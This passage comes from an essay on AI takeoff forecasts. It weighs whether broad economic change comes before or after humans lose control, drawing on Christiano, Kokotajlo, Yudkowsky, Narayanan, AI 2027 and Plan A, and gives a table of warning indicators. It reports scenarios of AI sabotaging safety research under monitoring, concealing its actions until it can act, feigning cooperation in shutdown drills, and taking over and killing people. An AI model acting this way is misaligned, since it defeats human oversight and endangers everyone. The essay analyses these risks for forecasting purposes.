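He says that his arguments are not conclusive and that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. He also describes a case in which passing Christiano's test for a slow takeoff doesn't establish that the economy changed first. A government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but for some time it is too expensive to transform the economy. World output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow, although people lost control before growth sped up.

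Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions leading up to the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures give people a warning, whether the AI systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects are near the front, and how strange the world has become. By these standards, 2026 had some features of a slow takeoff even though growth was ordinary. The agents that broke into Hugging Face provided a warning, and several companies had advanced models.

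Yudkowsky rejects Christiano's second premise. In his 2021 comments on *Takeoff speeds*, he says he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He argues that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 10% of the effect, just as chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but no space programme. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would still have a reason to behave well, but if it could hide everything, it would have a reason to act.

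Christiano had anticipated the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every version of AI useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Programmers' experience supports this, because AI became valuable to them long before it could do their whole job. But it doesn't show that the most dangerous abilities will also develop smoothly, since developers aren't selecting for those.

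### What the order depends on

Yudkowsky and Narayanan both accept that AI can be slow to spread through the economy, though they disagree about much else. Yudkowsky points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes most of the time, and Narayanan makes much the same argument about business. But Narayanan thinks AI also has to learn dangerous skills slowly, through contact with the real world, while Yudkowsky thinks a capable enough system would find a way around the obstacles. Each could be right about different skills. An AI can practise hacking in a laboratory, but it can't practise running a country there. Low adoption by businesses is therefore weak evidence about AI's ability to hack, and rather better evidence about its ability to run a country.

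Secrecy could limit the economic effects of AI's abilities even if businesses were eager to adopt it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, only about 200 employees and 50 officials, along with Chinese spies, know the full abilities of a model that a fictional American company called OpenBrain has in January 2027. OpenBrain had promised to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the Institute learns nothing. By March, OpenBrain has a later model, Agent-3, that is a superhuman programmer. It releases a cheaper, weaker version to the public in July.

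The economy can't respond to a model that nobody outside the company can use. Real companies also use models internally before release, as METR found at Anthropic, but a short delay for testing is very different from hiding a system for months.

The third factor is how quickly AI speeds up its own development. *AI 2027* estimates that human researchers would need about three and a half years, or 42 months, to get from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman AI researcher. It then assumes that AI makes this work 5 times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end. If *x* is the share of the work already done and the speed-up grows exponentially with it, the time needed is

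$$\int_0^1 \frac{42}{5 \times 5^{x}}\,dx \approx 4.2 \text{ months}$$

If the speed-up rose only from 2 to 5, the same work would take about 14 months. An economy growing at 3% a year expands by about 1% in four months and 3.5% in fourteen. In either case, few firms could reorganise around a new AI system before a much better one existed. The economy would change first only if less capable AI were already in wide use when this feedback began, or if the feedback were much weaker.

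### Three possible progressions

Three detailed accounts put the stages together in different ways: *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", and the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*.

| | *AI 2027*, if the race continues | "AI as Normal Technology" | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up AI research | A company uses its best AI on its own research | Better tools, within limits set by real-world learning | Governments raise a shared limit on AI's abilities |
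| What changes the economy | AI systems build robots, from 2028 | Organisations slowly rebuild their work | Experts' work becomes cheap, in the 2030s |
| What decides who has control | Leaders keep using an AI they have reason to distrust | People keep directing and checking AI | Governments hand some powers to AI they trust, around 2040 |
| Who is in control at the end | Misaligned AI | People | AI and people, with separate powers |

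In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 3 times as fast in January 2027, 10 times in June and 50 times in September. By then a new system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. Its monitors find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead.

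The story then splits into two endings, which Eli Lifland, a co-author, describes in AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview. If the race continues, Agent-4 designs successors that share its goals, and government and business come to depend on them. An industrial explosion follows in 2028. By 2030, AI runs practically everything, even where people formally approve decisions, and it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. It waits until then partly to make sure it can survive without people.

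The economy therefore changes before the final catastrophe, but by the time factories are multiplying, the AI that directs them already has its own goals and people can no longer correct it. Control passes to AI before broad economic change if we date the loss from when the outcome is settled, and afterwards if we date it from when AI visibly runs everything.

In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design. The American AI turns out to be aligned, though this still depends on luck. Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending in which people had much longer to solve the problem, but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

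Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change than this. They expect that as AI does more of the work, people's jobs will shift towards deciding what it should do and checking it. In their view, people therefore stay in control throughout, and there is no date on which control passes to AI.

Slow adoption could slow AI development itself. In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, companies find that useful AI needs a lot of customisation, security review and staff training. The promised economic transformation doesn't arrive, investors lose interest in the largest projects, and private money for huge new training facilities runs out. *AI 2027* largely lacks this link between adoption and funding, since OpenBrain never struggles to pay for its next data centre.

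### Vast economic change without superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains its steps. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI advances convinces an American president that the country can't slow down safely while China keeps going. China accepts a deal because it is also worried and prefers an enforced tie to losing. The two countries control the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect, so neither has to trust the other.

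In the early 2030s, they raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. They then use huge numbers of these systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Meanwhile, output is growing about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), and the agreement limits growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, this payment rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That 64-fold rise is hard to reconcile with two doublings of output, which would give only a fourfold rise, unless the price adjustment accounts for much of the difference.

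In Plan A, the governments give the AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once they are convinced that it is aligned, while people still decide ordinary policy. Economic change comes well before any transfer of control, as in Christiano's forecast, but in Plan A this is because governments enforce that order.

They also can't wait indefinitely, because arms agreements tend to break down and AI gets cheaper to train. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a country using the hidden 1.5% of chips could produce a dangerous AI after a little over a decade.

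The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments follow such a plan and avoid catastrophe. The politics may be the weakest part of the plan. One commenter on the AI Futures Project post asks why an American government this alarmed would leave superintelligence to private companies instead of taking them over. Semafor reports the opposite criticism from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

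### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* was not meant to be right in every detail. It says progress after 2026 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. Lifland says he and his co-authors gave the specific goals of their misaligned AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being correct, and that they probably included too few surprising events.

The authors' later forecasts provide a continuing check on the scenario's pace. The scenario has a superhuman programmer arriving in March 2027, although its authors' median dates at publication ranged from 2028 to 2030. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the similar "automated coder" were roughly three to five years later than the scenario's date. By November, the authors' forecast for a superhuman AI researcher was back to 2027, the year given in the scenario.

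Research speed allows a more direct comparison between the scenario and reality. By the end of 2026 in the scenario, AI roughly doubles the speed of OpenBrain's progress in algorithms. Algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues' November estimate of 1.7 would put reality slightly ahead of the scenario, but METR's range of estimates is wide enough that reality could also be well behind.

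All of this concerns AI research. Nothing so far has tested the scenario's account of how control would pass to AI, which is the part that matters most for the order of the stages.

### How far the order is a choice

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, but they are doing the reverse. His suggestions include a rule requiring a company to use 80% of its computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. This would slow the feedback in AI research, leave more AI available to the rest of the economy, and so make Christiano's order more likely.

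He would also require companies to publish their research. He told Axios, in *First look*, that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. This would help outsiders check for danger and let competitors catch up, so that no company had a large secret lead.

The pauses of 2026 show that companies can slow down, but that a single pause changes little. If task horizons double every four months, they grow about 8% in two weeks. OpenAI's two-week pause in August delayed less growth than that, because some progress continued. The broader September pause had no fixed end, yet customers had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, within about two months. We can't tell from its release when full training resumed, because the company may have trained much of the model before the pause.

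Anthropic's position shows why voluntary restraint is difficult. Its chief executive called for a slower pace while the company's research was speeding up. He may sincerely want everyone to slow down but not want to do so alone. OpenBrain's leaders face the same problem in *AI 2027*. Plan A proposes addressing it through inspection, so that each side can slow down without relying on the other's promises.

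By late November 2026, the pauses were still decisions by individual companies, mostly in response to particular failures. No agreement bound their competitors, so the pauses were nothing like Plan A. The order of the stages is partly a choice, but most of the options that would change it require several companies or governments to decide together.

### What to watch

The indicators below cover the steps between the stages. They include the automation of AI research because it could lead to a loss of control without much economic change first. An indicator marked "leads" should appear before the step is complete, and one marked "lags" would mostly appear afterwards.

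| Step | Indicator | Leads or lags? | Who can observe it? | How could it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad economic change | Whole paid projects that clients accept from AI | Leads | Independent testers | Test projects have clearer instructions than most work |
| Broad economic change | Productivity across many industries | Lags | Statistical agencies | The cost of reorganising can hide early gains |
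| Automated AI research | How much research would slow without the human researchers | Leads | AI companies and evaluators they admit | Nobody runs the experiment, so the answer is a guess |
| Automated AI research | The gap between internal and public models | Leads | AI companies | A company may delay a release for commercial reasons |
| Sudden loss of control | Agents that exceed their instructions | Leads | AI companies and victims | Fewer reports may mean better concealment |
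| Sudden loss of control | Drills in which people overrule or shut down AI | Leads | Governments and operators | An AI might cooperate until it expects to win |
| Sudden loss of control | World output growing by 19% a year | May lead or lag | Anyone | It could start after the point of no return |
| Gradual loss of control | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Leads | Finance ministries | Leaders may serve people they don't need, or neglect those they do |
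| Gradual loss of control | Workers' share of national income | Leads, but perhaps not by much | Statistical agencies | Pay for bottleneck tasks may rise before it collapses |

Public statistics mostly cover the economy, while the earliest signs of automated research are inside a few companies. Someone who relied on those statistics would therefore notice in time if events followed Christiano's order, but could miss it if they followed Kokotajlo's. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as METR had at Anthropic, would fill part of this gap if they could publish enough for others to check their conclusions.

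Several indicators together are more informative than any one alone. If research was speeding up inside the companies and the gap between internal and public models was widening, but productivity was flat, control could be at risk before the economy changed much. If clients were accepting far more of AI's work and productivity was rising, but research kept a steady pace, broad economic change would probably come first, and wages and tax revenue would be the indicators to watch.
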